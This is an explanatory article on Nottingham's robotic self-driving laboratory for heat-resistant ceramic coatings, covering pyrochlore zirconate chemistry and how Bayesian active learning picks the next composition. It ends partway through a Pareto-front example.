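# The University of Nottingham's self-driving laboratory for heat-resistant coatings

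## What the Nottingham team announced

On 26 October 2026, the University of Nottingham announced a self-driving laboratory that combines a robotic system for preparing ceramic samples with a machine-learning method that suggests which ceramics to prepare. The team behind it works at the university's Centre of Excellence in Coating and Surface Engineering and is mainly interested in thermal barrier coatings, thin ceramic layers that reduce the heat reaching the metal parts beneath them. Turbine blades in jet engines have these coatings. According to UKARC, a British consortium for aerospace research, a layer about a fifth of a millimetre thick can keep the surface of the metal 200 to 300 °C cooler than the hot gas.

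"Self-driving laboratory" has a fairly strict meaning: machines carry out the experiments, and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. Robots alone don't meet that definition, and neither does an algorithm that chooses experiments for people to do by hand. The Nottingham announcement mentions both robots and an algorithm, so how much of the process of discovering a coating is automated depends on what each did and whether they worked together.

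### The machines and the demonstrations

The robotics news site AZoRobotics reprinted the university's text as *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026), dated the following day. The system consists of two robotic arms, a specially designed liquid-dispensing tool, laboratory equipment that includes a furnace, and purpose-built software to coordinate them. Researchers looking for materials for extreme environments usually prepare, process and test a sample, then start again, with many separate steps in each round. Many laboratories already use robots for single steps. The university says it is harder to connect chemical preparation, sample handling and high-temperature furnace work into one reliable workflow.

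The university claims something looser than a single achievement in which an AI picked new ceramics and robots made them, though the results are easy to read that way.

The team calibrated the dispensing tool with different liquids and found that it dispensed them accurately. Calibration means comparing the amount the tool delivers with the amount set in the software, and correcting for the difference. The proportions of the liquids determine the proportions of the metals in the finished ceramic, so a consistent error would produce a material slightly different from the one on the list, and the team would record every later measurement under the wrong composition. The university does not say in the announcement how large the remaining errors were.

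The team also had the machines run a preparation from beginning to end. The system mixed a precursor solution, a liquid containing the metals of the intended ceramic, and transferred the material for processing in a furnace, where heat turns such a precursor into an oxide. It then controlled the cooling and retrieved the sample. This is the strongest evidence in the announcement that the separate machines work as one system, since each step has to leave the material in a state and a place that the next step can use. It shows that the sequence can run, but estimating a success rate would take many runs, and the university does not say how many there were. The sequence also does not include any test of the sample after it leaves the furnace.

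The team also used active learning to choose materials. In this method, a model trained on past results is used to select the experiments likely to be most useful next. According to the announcement, as reprinted by AZoRobotics, with the help of this method "the researchers identified and prepared several candidate materials". All have the pyrochlore crystal structure, which interests coating makers because some ceramics with that structure conduct heat poorly. The university does not say whether the robots prepared these materials.

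Active learning does not require a robot. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a cycle in which a model proposes a candidate, an "oracle" evaluates it, and the result goes back into the model. The oracle can be an experiment or a computer simulation. A group could therefore run the whole selection on a computer, or on data from years of manual work, and have a technician make the best candidates in an ordinary furnace. The announcement is compatible with the Nottingham team making its pyrochlores this way and developing the robotic sequence in parallel, but also with robots making every one of them.

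The university quotes two members of the team, and both emphasise engineering. Tanvir Hussain is Professor of Coatings and Surface Engineering and, according to the University of Nottingham's *Professor Tanvir Hussain* page, head of the centre. He said a key challenge was getting robots to work reliably across different stages of an experiment, particularly when it combines liquid handling with high temperatures. He said the project deals with a significant part of this problem and opens the way to "further integration" with software that plans and optimises experiments, which suggests that the robots and the planning algorithm may still be partly separate. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026), in the trade magazine Laboratory News, reports that Mohammadreza Lalegani Dezaki, a research fellow in mechanical and manufacturing engineering,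 described the aim as connecting operations that people normally perform separately into a single robotic workflow.

The team's choice of journal fits this reading, since Attwood notes that the article appeared in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which is not a ceramics journal. The researchers call the platform a foundation for more autonomous and reproducible research, and say it could reduce manual work and handle more samples. The pyrochlores remain candidates for a coating, and nobody at Nottingham has announced a coating from this laboratory.

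### Choose, make, measure, learn

The idea of a laboratory that chooses its own experiments predates the current wave of AI. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the modern form to Eve, a robot system for early-stage drug discovery that King and colleagues described in 2015. Eve screened chemical compounds, trained a model on the results and used the model to choose which compounds to screen next. King helped build Eve, and so has an interest in the claim that it founded the field, but draws a useful definition from it: a self-driving laboratory autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined in advance.

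King describes the work as a cycle. The system stores a representation of current knowledge, selects the next experiment and translates it into a protocol that machines can follow. Laboratory equipment carries out the protocol, and the system then collects and analyses the data, updates its model and starts again. When these steps run one after another with no person in between, they form a closed loop. King calls automation a self-driving laboratory only when this loop includes selecting experiments and interpreting results. By that standard, two robot arms and a furnace only make the samples, so even if they work well together, the Nottingham loop may not be closed.

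A much simpler system shows what a closed loop looks like in practice. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a commercial laboratory robot to try to match a target colour. The robot had water and red, yellow and blue dye solutions made with grocery-store food colouring. For each attempt, it pipetted a combination of these four liquids, always totalling 250 microlitres, into one small well of a plastic plate and mixed them. An instrument then measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. An algorithm compared the reading with the target, revised its model of how the dyes behave and picked the volumes for the next attempt.

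Each campaign ran for 48 rounds over about four hours without human intervention. In the campaigns that used a conventional optimisation algorithm, the first 12 mixtures were random, to give the model data to learn from, and the algorithm chose the other 36. It matched one target at the 21st mixture and another at the 34th. It never matched the third, although the robot mixed and measured without a fault throughout.

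Ceramics are harder to automate than the dyes in Qin and colleagues' experiment. The dye mixtures were ready as soon as the robot had stirred them, and a plate reader could measure the property of interest where the robot worked. A ceramic sample has to be heated in a furnace and cooled before it can be measured. The property that matters for a thermal barrier is thermal conductivity, meaning how readily the material conducts heat, and a colour reading does not reveal it. Making the samples is also more difficult because it involves wet chemistry, transport and high temperatures, and this is the part the Nottingham team demonstrated in its automated sequence. If a person must then carry each sample to an instrument and type the result into a computer, those manual steps will limit the speed of the cycle, however fast the robot arms move.

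### The fellowship behind the laboratory

The money and the plan date from 2021, when Hussain received a five-year fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of engineering research in Britain, under the title "Advanced ceramics from liquid feedstock for aerospace propulsion". Hussain's staff page at the University of Nottingham lists the fellowship as running from 2021 to 2026 with a value of £2,122,347. Advanced Materials & Processes (2021), the magazine of a materials society, put the sum at nearly $3 million in its July/August issue. The University of Toronto's *Professor Tanvir Hussain* profile gives a smaller figure of £1.7 million. The two sterling figures probably refer to the same award, since British research councils normally pay 80 per cent of the full cost of a grant, and 80 per cent of £2,122,347 is just under £1.7 million.

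Hussain's case for the fellowship, as UKARC published it, was that existing ways of discovering and producing new ceramics are "wasteful, costly and energy inefficient". Hussain proposed to combine AI with chemistry and to tailor ceramics to particular uses. Besides thermal barriers, the programme covered electrolytes for fuel cells, insulation for the motors of electric aircraft, coatings that protect ceramic composites from steam, and layers that resist wear and corrosion. Its partners included Rolls-Royce, the Austrian materials company Treibacher Industrie and several universities. The long-term vision was a centre of excellence in ceramic coatings, and the University of Nottingham now presents the fellowship as the grant that set up the present centre. The October 2026 announcement came in the fellowship's last listed year.

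Much of the laboratory's design follows from the "liquid feedstock" mentioned in the title. Hussain's group makes coatings by plasma spraying, in which a jet of ionised gas heats the coating material and drives it onto a surface. The feed can be a fine powder suspended in a liquid or a precursor solution that turns into ceramic on the way to the surface. A machine that mixes precursor solutions can therefore send the same mixture to a furnace to make a sample for study, or to the spray to make a coating.

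The group had built a similar machine before the 2026 announcement. In the University of Nottingham's *What do you know about the fellowship?*, the centre calls it the materials discovery apparatus and says it is for dispensing and mixing different compositions before spraying. The compositions for thermal barriers were to be zirconates (oxides containing zirconium) with added lanthanides (the family of metals that begins with lanthanum). A direct feed to the plasma spray would allow both quick trials and larger-scale production. To help choose compositions likely to succeed, the centre also connected the apparatus to a graph neural network, a model that represents a material as points and links, much as a chemist draws atoms and bonds.

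A University of Nottingham recruitment notice, available only in an undated copy, gives more detail about the hardware. It describes Raspberry Pi and Arduino boards that controlled a series of pumps and stepper motors, which turn in small exact increments. The boards are cheap computers and controllers that hobbyists also use. A machine-learning program written in Python supplied the compositions. A "cobot", a robotic arm built to work safely near people, delivered the material to a furnace or to the plasma spray. The university wrote that the laboratory developed a range of new compositions daily, then made them in the furnace and measured their structure and properties.

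The duties in the job advertisement suggest that the self-driving laboratory it describes was unfinished, because the successful applicant would have to connect parts of it. They would spend 24 months, divided equally between machine learning and automation, integrating the apparatus with a batch furnace and the associated characterisation, and working on the "close-loop development of coatings" with the plasma spray. The advertised design was the more ambitious one because its loop would have included finished coatings, whose performance depends on the porosity and cracks created by spraying as well as on composition.

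The university has not said how much of that apparatus is used in the new laboratory. The new system probably grew out of the earlier one, since both come from the same centre and take material from liquid precursor to furnace. However, the new system has two arms and a specially designed dispensing tool, while the notice mentions a single cobot. Of the duties listed in the advertisement, the 2026 demonstration achieves the link between liquid mixing and the furnace. The automated sequence ends when the arm retrieves the sample, before any characterisation, and does not include plasma spraying.

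## What a heat-resistant coating must do, and why pyrochlores are candidates

A thermal barrier coating protects a turbine blade only because air flowing through channels in the metal also cools the blade from inside. Without this air, the coating would merely delay the metal's rise to the temperature of the combustion gas outside. The air carries heat away, so heat flows steadily inwards from the gas and the temperature falls along the way. Because the ceramic coating conducts heat poorly, a large share of that drop occurs across it, which leaves the metal beneath cooler.

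For a flat layer in steady conditions, the temperature drop across the coating is

ΔT = qd/k

where q is the heat flux (the power crossing each square metre), d is the thickness and k is the thermal conductivity. Clarke, Oechsner and Padture (2012), in *Thermal-barrier coatings for more efficient gas-turbine engines*, put the heat flux in an engine at about 1 megawatt per square metre. At that flux, a coating 0.2 mm thick with a conductivity of 2.0 W/m·K gives a drop of 100 K. A ceramic with a conductivity of 1.5 W/m·K would raise the drop to about 133 K.

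The real gain is slightly smaller, because better insulation also reduces the heat flux. If the gas and the cooling air are 1,000 K apart, changing the ceramic lowers the flux by about 3 per cent, and the temperature drop across the coating comes to 129 K. Engine designers can use the gain of about 30 K to make the blade last longer, run hotter gas through the turbine, or divert less air for cooling. A thicker coating would also increase the drop, but it would add weight to a part that spins at high speed.

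### The layers on a blade

The ceramic is the outermost of several layers. The blade is a superalloy, usually nickel-based, that stays strong at high temperatures. A metallic bond coat containing aluminium covers the blade and must stay below about 1,150 °C, according to Clarke and colleagues. Oxygen passes easily through the ceramic and reacts with the bond coat, forming a thin layer of aluminium oxide, or alumina. This layer slows further oxidation, so a new ceramic must be compatible with it as well as with the metal.

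The ceramic also has to stay attached through thousands of hours of engine operation, as its temperature cycles between roughly 1,300 °C and room temperature. In the same journal issue, Pan, Phillpot and colleagues (2012), in *Low thermal conductivity oxides*, give thermal expansion coefficients of 16 millionths per kelvin for a typical superalloy and 10.7 millionths for yttria-stabilised zirconia, the established coating ceramic. A 10 cm blade cooled by 1,000 K would shorten by 1.6 mm, while an unattached strip of the ceramic of the same length would shorten by only 1.07 mm. A coating bonded to the blade has to accommodate that difference without breaking off.

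Manufacturers deliberately leave about 15 per cent of a typical coating as empty space, in the form of pores and fine cracks, which makes it more flexible and a better insulator. If the coating breaks off, the metal blade is exposed to gas that is often hotter than the blade's melting point.

### Yttria-stabilised zirconia and its limits

The standard ceramic is zirconium oxide (zirconia) with about 7 per cent yttrium oxide by weight. Pure zirconia would not survive in an engine because its crystals change from a tetragonal form to a monoclinic one as it cools, and expand enough to crack a coating. The expansion is 3 to 5 per cent, according to Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Review on the Evolution of Thermal and Environmental Barrier Coating Systems*. Yttrium keeps the ceramic in a special tetragonal form that is metastable, meaning that a more stable arrangement exists but the atoms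 move too slowly to reach it.

This form is also unusually tough for a ceramic. It contains small regions whose crystals are stretched in different directions, and stress near the tip of a crack can switch a region from one direction to another. This switching works at engine temperatures and absorbs energy that would otherwise extend the crack. Any replacement has to compete with zirconia on toughness as well as insulation.

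Problems begin at around 1,200 °C, although this is not a sharp limit. Above it, atoms move fast enough for the metastable form to separate into regions with more yttrium and regions with less. The yttrium-poor regions turn monoclinic and expand when the engine cools. Pan and colleagues report that monoclinic zirconia becomes detectable only after more than 100 hours above 1,350 °C, so a short overheating matters much less than long service. Faster atomic movement also causes sintering, in which ceramic grains fuse together and pores close. The coating then conducts heat better and becomes stiffer, both of which are undesirable.

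Sand, dust and volcanic ash that engines take in with the air also damage the coating. At around 1,200 °C or above, they can melt on its surface into a glass called CMAS (calcium-magnesium-alumino-silicate). The molten glass soaks into the pores and cracks that make the coating flexible, then hardens there as the engine cools.

CMAS also attacks the zirconia chemically. *Chemical Stability between NiCr2O4 Material and Molten Calcium-Magnesium-Alumino-Silicate (CMAS) at High Temperature* explains that the melt dissolves the ceramic, but holds less zirconium than yttrium. Zirconia therefore crystallises out again with too little yttrium to stabilise it, and the new grains expand as they turn monoclinic on cooling. According to the paper, this cuts the coating's service life by about half.

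### From fluorite to pyrochlore

Rare-earth zirconates are among the main candidates to replace yttria-stabilised zirconia. The rare earths are scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Many of their zirconates have the pyrochlore structure, a variation on the simpler fluorite structure.

In the fluorite structure, each cube contains four metal atoms and eight oxygen atoms, counting only the part of each shared atom that lies inside the cube. If two of the metal atoms are zirconium, with a charge of +4 each, and two are a rare earth, with a charge of +3 each, their charges total +14, which seven oxygen ions with a charge of −2 each balance exactly. One of the eight oxygen sites must therefore be empty. This gives the pyrochlore formula A₂B₂O₇, where A is the rare earth and B is zirconium.

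In a pyrochlore, the two metals and the vacancies (the empty oxygen sites) are arranged in a regular pattern. The repeating unit consists of eight of the small cubes and contains 88 atoms. The same ingredients can also form a disordered structure called defect fluorite, in which the metals are mixed at random and each oxygen site has a seven-in-eight chance of being occupied.

A simple rule predicts which structure will form. Divide the radius of the rare-earth ion by that of the zirconium ion. According to Pearl, Holliman and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Characterization of Compositionally Complex (Gd/Ho/Er/Dy)2Zr2O7 Thin Film Combinatorial Library*, a ratio between 1.46 and 1.78 favours pyrochlore and a smaller one favours defect fluorite. Their radii, in picometres (trillionths of a metre), give these results with a zirconium radius of 72:

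| Rare earth | Radius (pm) | Ratio | Predicted structure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gadolinium | 105.3 | 1.46 | On the boundary |
| Dysprosium | 102.7 | 1.43 | Defect fluorite |
| Holmium | 101.5 | 1.41 | Defect fluorite |
| Erbium | 100.4 | 1.39 | Defect fluorite |

The rule is less clear-cut near the boundary. Pearl and colleagues describe dysprosium as the last lanthanide to form a pyrochlore, although the radii they give put it on the fluorite side, where Pan and colleagues also place it. Gadolinium zirconate can take either form, depending on how it has been heated. For a mixture, the average radius gives a first estimate. Equal amounts of gadolinium and dysprosium have a ratio of 1.44, so they should form defect fluorite. Most pyrochlore zirconates therefore contain the larger rare earths, from lanthanum to gadolinium.

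### Why these ceramics conduct heat poorly

Heat moves through these oxides mainly as vibrations of the crystal, which physicists describe as waves called phonons. A textbook approximation for the conductivity is

k = Cvℓ/3

where C is the heat capacity per unit volume, v is the speed of the waves and ℓ is the average distance they travel before something scatters them. At high temperatures C changes little, so a good insulator needs slow waves, frequent scattering or both. There is a limit to what scattering can do, because ℓ cannot usefully become shorter than the distance between neighbouring atoms.

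Vacancies scatter the waves because they interrupt the pattern of atoms and bonds. They cause most of the scattering in yttria-stabilised zirconia, since yttrium and zirconium atoms have nearly the same mass. In the standard coating, about one oxygen site in 50 is empty, compared with one in eight in a pyrochlore. This comparison overstates the pyrochlore's advantage, because its vacancies form a regular pattern that is part of the crystal, and they disturb the waves less than randomly placed ones.

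Pyrochlore's larger repeating pattern also reduces heat conduction. Its smallest repeating unit contains 22 atoms, compared with three in fluorite, and each atom adds three kinds of vibration. In any crystal, only three kinds are acoustic, like sound waves, and these carry most of the heat. The rest, 63 in pyrochlore and six in fluorite, are optical vibrations, in which atoms within the unit move against one another. Optical vibrations generally travel slowly, and they scatter the acoustic waves.

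Heavy rare-earth atoms also vibrate slowly, and some sit loosely enough in the crystal to "rattle". *The Role of Low-lying Optical Phonons in Lattice Thermal Conductance (2015)* notes that earlier researchers had proposed both rattling and vacancies as reasons for the low thermal conductivity of pyrochlores. But those explanations did not account for the differences between rare earths.

Mixing different metals adds irregularities in mass and size, which can greatly reduce thermal conductivity. Pan and colleagues cite lanthanum zirconate, whose conductivity fell from about 1.55 to 0.9 W/m·K, at least up to about 800 °C, when researchers added 30 per cent gadolinium. At 0.9 W/m·K, the 0.2 mm coating in the earlier example would give a temperature drop of 222 K.

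An earlier study of 18 mixed pyrochlores found that greater variation in atomic size went with lower conductivity, but Pearl and colleagues did not find the lowest conductivity where the predicted variation was greatest. They deposited a thin film from four metal targets, each containing zirconium and a different rare earth, so that the proportions changed gradually across a disc 100 mm wide, and then mapped the conductivity with lasers. The lowest values were in an area rich in dysprosium and gadolinium, away from the equal mixture, and the minimum coincided with the widest spacing of the crystal lattice.

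The film was just over a micrometre thick and had the defect fluorite structure, so its best composition may not be the best for a pyrochlore coating. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify testing only equal mixtures or ranking candidates by size variation alone.

Measurements from different laboratories are also hard to compare. For yttria-stabilised zirconia, Pan and colleagues give a range of 1.2 to 1.8 W/m·K depending on processing, but elsewhere call 2.5 W/m·K typical. The lower figures probably describe porous coatings and the higher one dense ceramic. For several dense rare-earth zirconates, Pan and colleagues give 1.1 to 1.7 W/m·K between 700 and 1,200 °C. A dense pyrochlore at 1.5 W/m·K therefore insulates better than dense zirconia, but not necessarily better than the porous zirconia already on a blade.

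Published thermal conductivities can differ even for a single compound. Pearl and colleagues cite 1.6 W/m·K for gadolinium zirconate, while *Impact of isovalent and aliovalent substitution on the mechanical and thermal properties* cites measurements of 1.15 to 1.43 W/m·K. Differences in temperature, density and preparation could explain the gap, which is as large as many of the improvements researchers are looking for.

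### The drawbacks of the zirconates

A heat-resistant coating must stay attached as well as conduct little heat. Ren and colleagues describe low toughness as a critical obstacle for pyrochlores. Gadolinium zirconate is typically much less tough than yttria-stabilised zirconia, and its coatings can break away early during severe heating and cooling. Zirconates also tend to react with the protective alumina layer on the bond coat. The reaction consumes this layer and forms aluminates where the coating has to adhere.

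The evidence on thermal expansion is less clear. Ren and colleagues call the expansion of these zirconates relatively low and warn of a severe mismatch with the metal. *Improving Corrosion Resistance of Rare Earth Zirconates to Calcium–Magnesium–Alumina–Silicate Molten Salt* calls it high and gives a range of 9 to 11 millionths per kelvin. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because that whole range is well below the superalloy's 16. The top of the range is about equal to the expansion of yttria-stabilised zirconia, and the bottom is a worse match for the metal.

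A common solution is to use both ceramics, with a tough layer of yttria-stabilised zirconia next to the alumina and a zirconate layer on top. This keeps the zirconate from touching the alumina and puts it in the hottest position, where its better resistance to sintering is useful. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-layer coatings of this kind outlasted plain yttria-stabilised zirconia under repeated heating and CMAS attack. The drawbacks are another layer to manufacture and another boundary where cracks can spread.

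The zirconate layer can also resist CMAS. In one experiment described in the review, a coating of gadolinium zirconate with some ytterbium reacted with the melt and formed a dense layer within an hour. The dense layer stopped more melt from soaking in, and its thickness barely changed between 1 and 100 hours of exposure. A fast reaction helps here if it seals the surface before the melt gets deep into the pores.

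### How many mixtures are there?

A chemist with 17 rare earths to choose from can make only 17 zirconates that contain a single rare earth, but there are 6,188 ways to choose five. If the proportions change in steps of 10 per cent and each chosen element makes up at least 10 per cent of the rare-earth content, each set of five can be mixed in 126 ratios, which gives 779,688 compositions. Adding the mixtures of two, three and four rare earths and the 17 pure zirconates brings the total to 1,005,329.

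Many of these are poor choices. Promethium is radioactive, and there is little or no experimental evidence that scandium zirconate exists as a compound. Removing both elements still leaves 378,378 five-element mixtures, which would take more than a century to make at ten a day. The radius rule could exclude many more without an experiment. But with all 17 elements, smaller steps of 5 per cent would give almost 24 million five-element mixtures, and replacing some of the zirconium with another metal would add more.

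This is why a method for choosing the next composition, such as active learning, could save more time than a faster robot. Thin films like the one Pearl and colleagues made offer another way to examine many compositions. Their detailed map had a spacing of 0.1 mm over a square 5 cm wide, or about 250,000 points from one film. But all those points belonged to one family of four rare earths, and many neighbouring points had almost identical compositions.

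### Zirconates and tantalates compared by computer

Calculations can also shorten the list of candidates before anyone prepares a sample. In *A data-driven comparative study of thermomechanical properties*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the zirconates with rare-earth tantalates with the formula RE₃TaO₇, where RE is a rare earth and Ta is tantalum. They covered all 17 rare earths in both families, for a total of 34 pure compounds.

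They began with density functional theory, a way of calculating the energy of a crystal from the behaviour of its electrons. Comparing the energies of different structures showed which should be most stable. Calculating how the energy changed as the crystal was compressed or distorted gave its stiffness. They then estimated the conductivity with the Slack equation:

k = A M Θ³ V^(1/3) / (n^(2/3) T γ²)

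Here A is a constant, M is the average atomic mass, V is the atomic volume, n is the number of atoms in the unit cell and T is the temperature. The Debye temperature, Θ, rises with the frequency of the vibrations, and γ describes how strongly those frequencies depend on volume. Heavier atoms lower k if everything else stays the same. Although M is in the numerator, Θ is inversely proportional to the square root of mass, and the equation cubes Θ, which more than offsets the increase in M.

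After correction for 5 per cent porosity, the calculated thermal conductivities at 300 K, about room temperature, were 1.7 to 2.8 W/m·K for the zirconates and 0.76 to 1.52 W/m·K for the tantalates. The tantalates' conductivities stayed lower up to 1,800 K (about 1,527 °C), the top of the modelled range. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tantalates' less symmetrical crystals, and partly to their heavier atoms and greater disorder.

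The ranking is more convincing than the exact values. Zhang and colleagues say that models of this type have come within 15 per cent of experiments on rare-earth oxides. Yet the measured values for gadolinium zirconate, 1.15 to 1.43 W/m·K, are below the lowest they calculated for any zirconate. Porosity in the measured samples could explain some of the difference. The thermal conductivity calculations also treated every zirconate as a pyrochlore, including those with small rare earths, which normally form defect fluorite.

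The team estimated each crystal's toughness from its stiffness and the energy needed to create new surfaces as it cracks. This gave about 1.8 MPa·m^½ for the zirconates and 1.6 for the tantalates, but experiments often find the tantalates tougher, with measured values for them ranging from 1.0 to 2.6. The model assumes a perfect crystal, while a real ceramic has pores, boundaries between grains and internal stresses that strongly affect whether a coating cracks. The calculation therefore can't settle which family is tougher.

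Zhang and colleagues also used machine learning to find which properties of the crystals best predicted conductivity and toughness. The most important were bond energy, variation in bond length and uneven electric charge. These are plausible guides for choosing new compounds, but the study had only 17 examples from each family, and several of the properties change together from one rare earth to the next. The calculations also did not include mixtures, which make up nearly all of the million compositions counted above.

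Tantalates are still serious competitors. For the related RETaO₄ family, *Unveiling the Corrosion Mechanisms of High‐Entropy RETaO4 Through In Situ Observation* reports a thermal conductivity of 1.3 W/m·K at 900 °C and describes a toughening mechanism like that of yttria-stabilised zirconia, in which regions of the crystal switch direction under stress. Pyrochlores lack this mechanism. If the Nottingham team searched only among pyrochlores, as its list of candidates suggests, its algorithm could not have proposed a tantalate.

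## How active learning chooses the next composition

Active learning can rank only the candidates that researchers include. For a search among pyrochlores, they first decide which metals to allow, how finely to vary the proportions and which property to improve. An algorithm then uses a model to score every untried composition, and the laboratory makes the one with the best score. The algorithm refits the model after each new measurement.

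Scoring even a million compositions takes little computation, but experiments are slow and expensive. According to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, including processing temperatures and times, and each round of experiments can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. Bayesian optimisation is the form of active learning that looks for the best material in as few experiments as possible. Researchers who wanted an accurate model of every composition would choose different experiments.

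### Starting data and a description in numbers

The first model needs some measurements, which can come from earlier work or from a new batch of samples. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* (Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues, 2026) recommends spreading a new batch widely over the possible experiments. One way to do this is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many slices as there are samples and places one sample in each slice.

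The first batch has no agreed size, and it often depends on the equipment's capacity. Maroulis and colleagues tuned the concentrations of four ingredients in an enzyme test. They began with 16 mixtures because their machine could not run more in one step, then ran four rounds of six, for a total of 40.

Some searches begin with no existing measurements. To handle this, a team at the University of Toronto makes and tests a few samples at a time and feeds each result back into the model, according to the university's *Researchers use AI to develop metal alloys that perform better*. The team found six promising new alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium in a few weeks.

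The algorithm also needs each composition as a list of numbers. The simplest list gives the share of each rare earth, so an equal mixture of gadolinium and dysprosium becomes 0.5, 0.5 and fifteen zeros. In this list, replacing gadolinium with dysprosium is as large a change as replacing it with lanthanum, although dysprosium's ion is much closer in size to gadolinium's. Researchers can therefore add properties such as the average ionic radius (104.0 picometres for this mixture), the spread of the radii and the average atomic mass. With these, a model can apply results for one element to another with a similar ion. Averages alone would lose information because two quite different mixtures can have the same average radius.

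### A prediction with an uncertainty

Most groups model conductivity with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar compositions have similar properties. Before any measurement, it gives every composition the same predicted conductivity, m, and the same uncertainty, s. The uncertainty is a standard deviation, so the true value should lie within that distance of the prediction about two-thirds of the time. A measurement then shifts the predictions for similar compositions and makes them more certain.

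With a single, perfectly accurate measurement y, the prediction μ and uncertainty σ for another composition are

μ = m + r(y − m)

σ = s√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two compositions. A common choice is r = exp(−d²/2L²), in which d is the distance between their lists of numbers and L sets how quickly the similarity fades.

Suppose a laboratory expects its ceramics to have a conductivity of 1.70 ± 0.30 W/m·K and measures one of them at 1.50. The model then gives these values for three others:

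| Distance from the measured composition | Correlation | Prediction (W/m·K) | Uncertainty (W/m·K) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 L | 0.98 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| L | 0.61 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 3 L | 0.01 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

The nearest composition gets almost the measured value and a small uncertainty. For the farthest one, the measurement makes practically no difference.

With many measurements, the same calculation uses matrices:

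μ = m + cᵀC⁻¹(y − m)

σ² = s² − cᵀC⁻¹c

The vector y now contains all the measurements, c contains the covariances (correlations multiplied by s²) between the candidate and each measured composition, and C contains the covariances among the measured compositions. Adding the expected measurement error to the diagonal of C stops the model from treating every result as exact.

The kernel is the rule that turns distance into correlation, and the choice of kernel can matter a lot. *Out-of-the-Box Tabular Foundation Models for Bayesian Optimization in Materials Discovery* (2026) compared seven kernels by replaying 15 finished campaigns from materials science and chemistry. In a replay, the algorithm has a description of every sample the original team measured, but receives a sample's result only after selecting it. One kernel did best on a silver-nanoparticle campaign and a perovskite campaign,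 but worst on a 3D-printing campaign. In two campaigns, the kernels differed from each other about as much as they differed from random choice.

A laboratory starting on a new family of ceramics can't know in advance which kernel will suit them. The same researchers therefore tested models that need no kernel and are already trained on large numbers of artificial data tables. A version of one such model, TabPFN, which Prior Labs develops, ranked first on both sets of campaigns. The researchers acknowledge that they selected the best version of each method after seeing the results, so the ranking needs confirmation in new experiments.

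### Scoring the candidates

An acquisition function combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one score. The simplest rule is to ignore the uncertainty and always make the composition with the lowest predicted conductivity. This tends to keep the search near the best material already found, because most of the low predictions are there.

Expected improvement is a common alternative. It is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best value so far, counting every result that fails to beat it as zero. When the aim is a low value, the formula is

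EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (b − μ)/σ

Here b is the best value so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

Suppose the best conductivity so far is 1.50 W/m·K. The model predicts 1.45 ± 0.05 for candidate A and 1.60 ± 0.30 for candidate B.

For A, z is 1, so EI = 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242 = 0.054.

For B, z is −0.33, so EI = −0.10 × 0.369 + 0.30 × 0.377 = 0.076.

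The laboratory therefore makes B first, although the model predicts that B will be worse than the material it already has. A has an 84 per cent chance of beating 1.50 and B only 37 per cent, but the average gain when A beats it is 0.06, compared with 0.21 for B.

Other rules can reverse the order. Choosing the lowest prediction or the highest probability of any improvement would favour A. A confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the prediction. With a multiple of 1, B's score of 1.30 is better than A's 1.40, but any multiple below 0.6 favours A. No rule was best throughout the 15 replayed campaigns.

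The next choice depends on B's measured conductivity. If it is 1.35, that becomes the value to beat. Assuming the prediction for A stays the same, A's expected improvement then falls to about 0.0004, so there is little reason to make it. If B's conductivity is 1.65, the value to beat remains 1.50 and A is again worth trying. That result also reduces the uncertainty about compositions similar to B.

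A furnace can heat several samples together, so choosing them one by one is wasteful. Taking the eight compositions with the highest scores could produce eight nearly identical ceramics. One solution is to choose the first composition, refit the model as if the measurement had matched the prediction, and then choose the second. Refitting lowers the model's uncertainty about similar compositions, so the next choice is usually a different kind of composition.

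### Where the method goes wrong

The choice between A and B depends on the model's estimate of uncertainty. If B's true uncertainty were 0.20, its expected improvement would be 0.040, and the laboratory should have tested A first. When the model overestimates uncertainty, the laboratory tests too many compositions that are unlikely to succeed, and when it underestimates uncertainty, the laboratory keeps testing compositions similar to those it already knows.

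These estimates are especially unreliable when there are few data. A mixture of 17 rare earths has 16 proportions that can vary independently, and 20 measurements cover very little of that space. A Gaussian process that uses only the proportions may give most candidates nearly the same prediction and uncertainty, so its first choices may be hardly better than random.

A model that combines conflicting published values, like those for gadolinium zirconate, can mistake a difference in porosity or temperature for an effect of composition. A single bad value can seriously distort the search if it becomes the record. If an unusually porous sample gave 1.20 in the example above, A's expected improvement would fall to practically zero and B's to 0.013, so the search would neglect A even though no dense sample had reached 1.20.

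Candidates unlike anything in the data are also risky, and some models underestimate the risk. A Gaussian process returns to its starting prediction and full uncertainty far from the measurements, as in the last row of the table. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and uses their spread as the uncertainty. Far from the data, the trees may all rely on the same few measurements and give similar predictions, so the spread is small even though the average is a guess.

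Even with a perfect model, an algorithm that selects only for low conductivity can choose a ceramic that is brittle or reacts with the alumina on the bond coat. Researchers can exclude such compositions in advance if they know a rule for recognising them. Otherwise, they have to measure toughness or stability as well and include it in the score.

### Several goals and the Pareto front

Two goals often conflict, and then no single composition is best. The Pareto front is the set of materials that no other material beats on one goal without being worse on another. These invented ceramics show how it works:

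| Ceramic | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Toughness (MPa·m^½) |
|---|---:|---:|
| C | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.45 | 1.8 |
| E | 1.55 | 1.5 |

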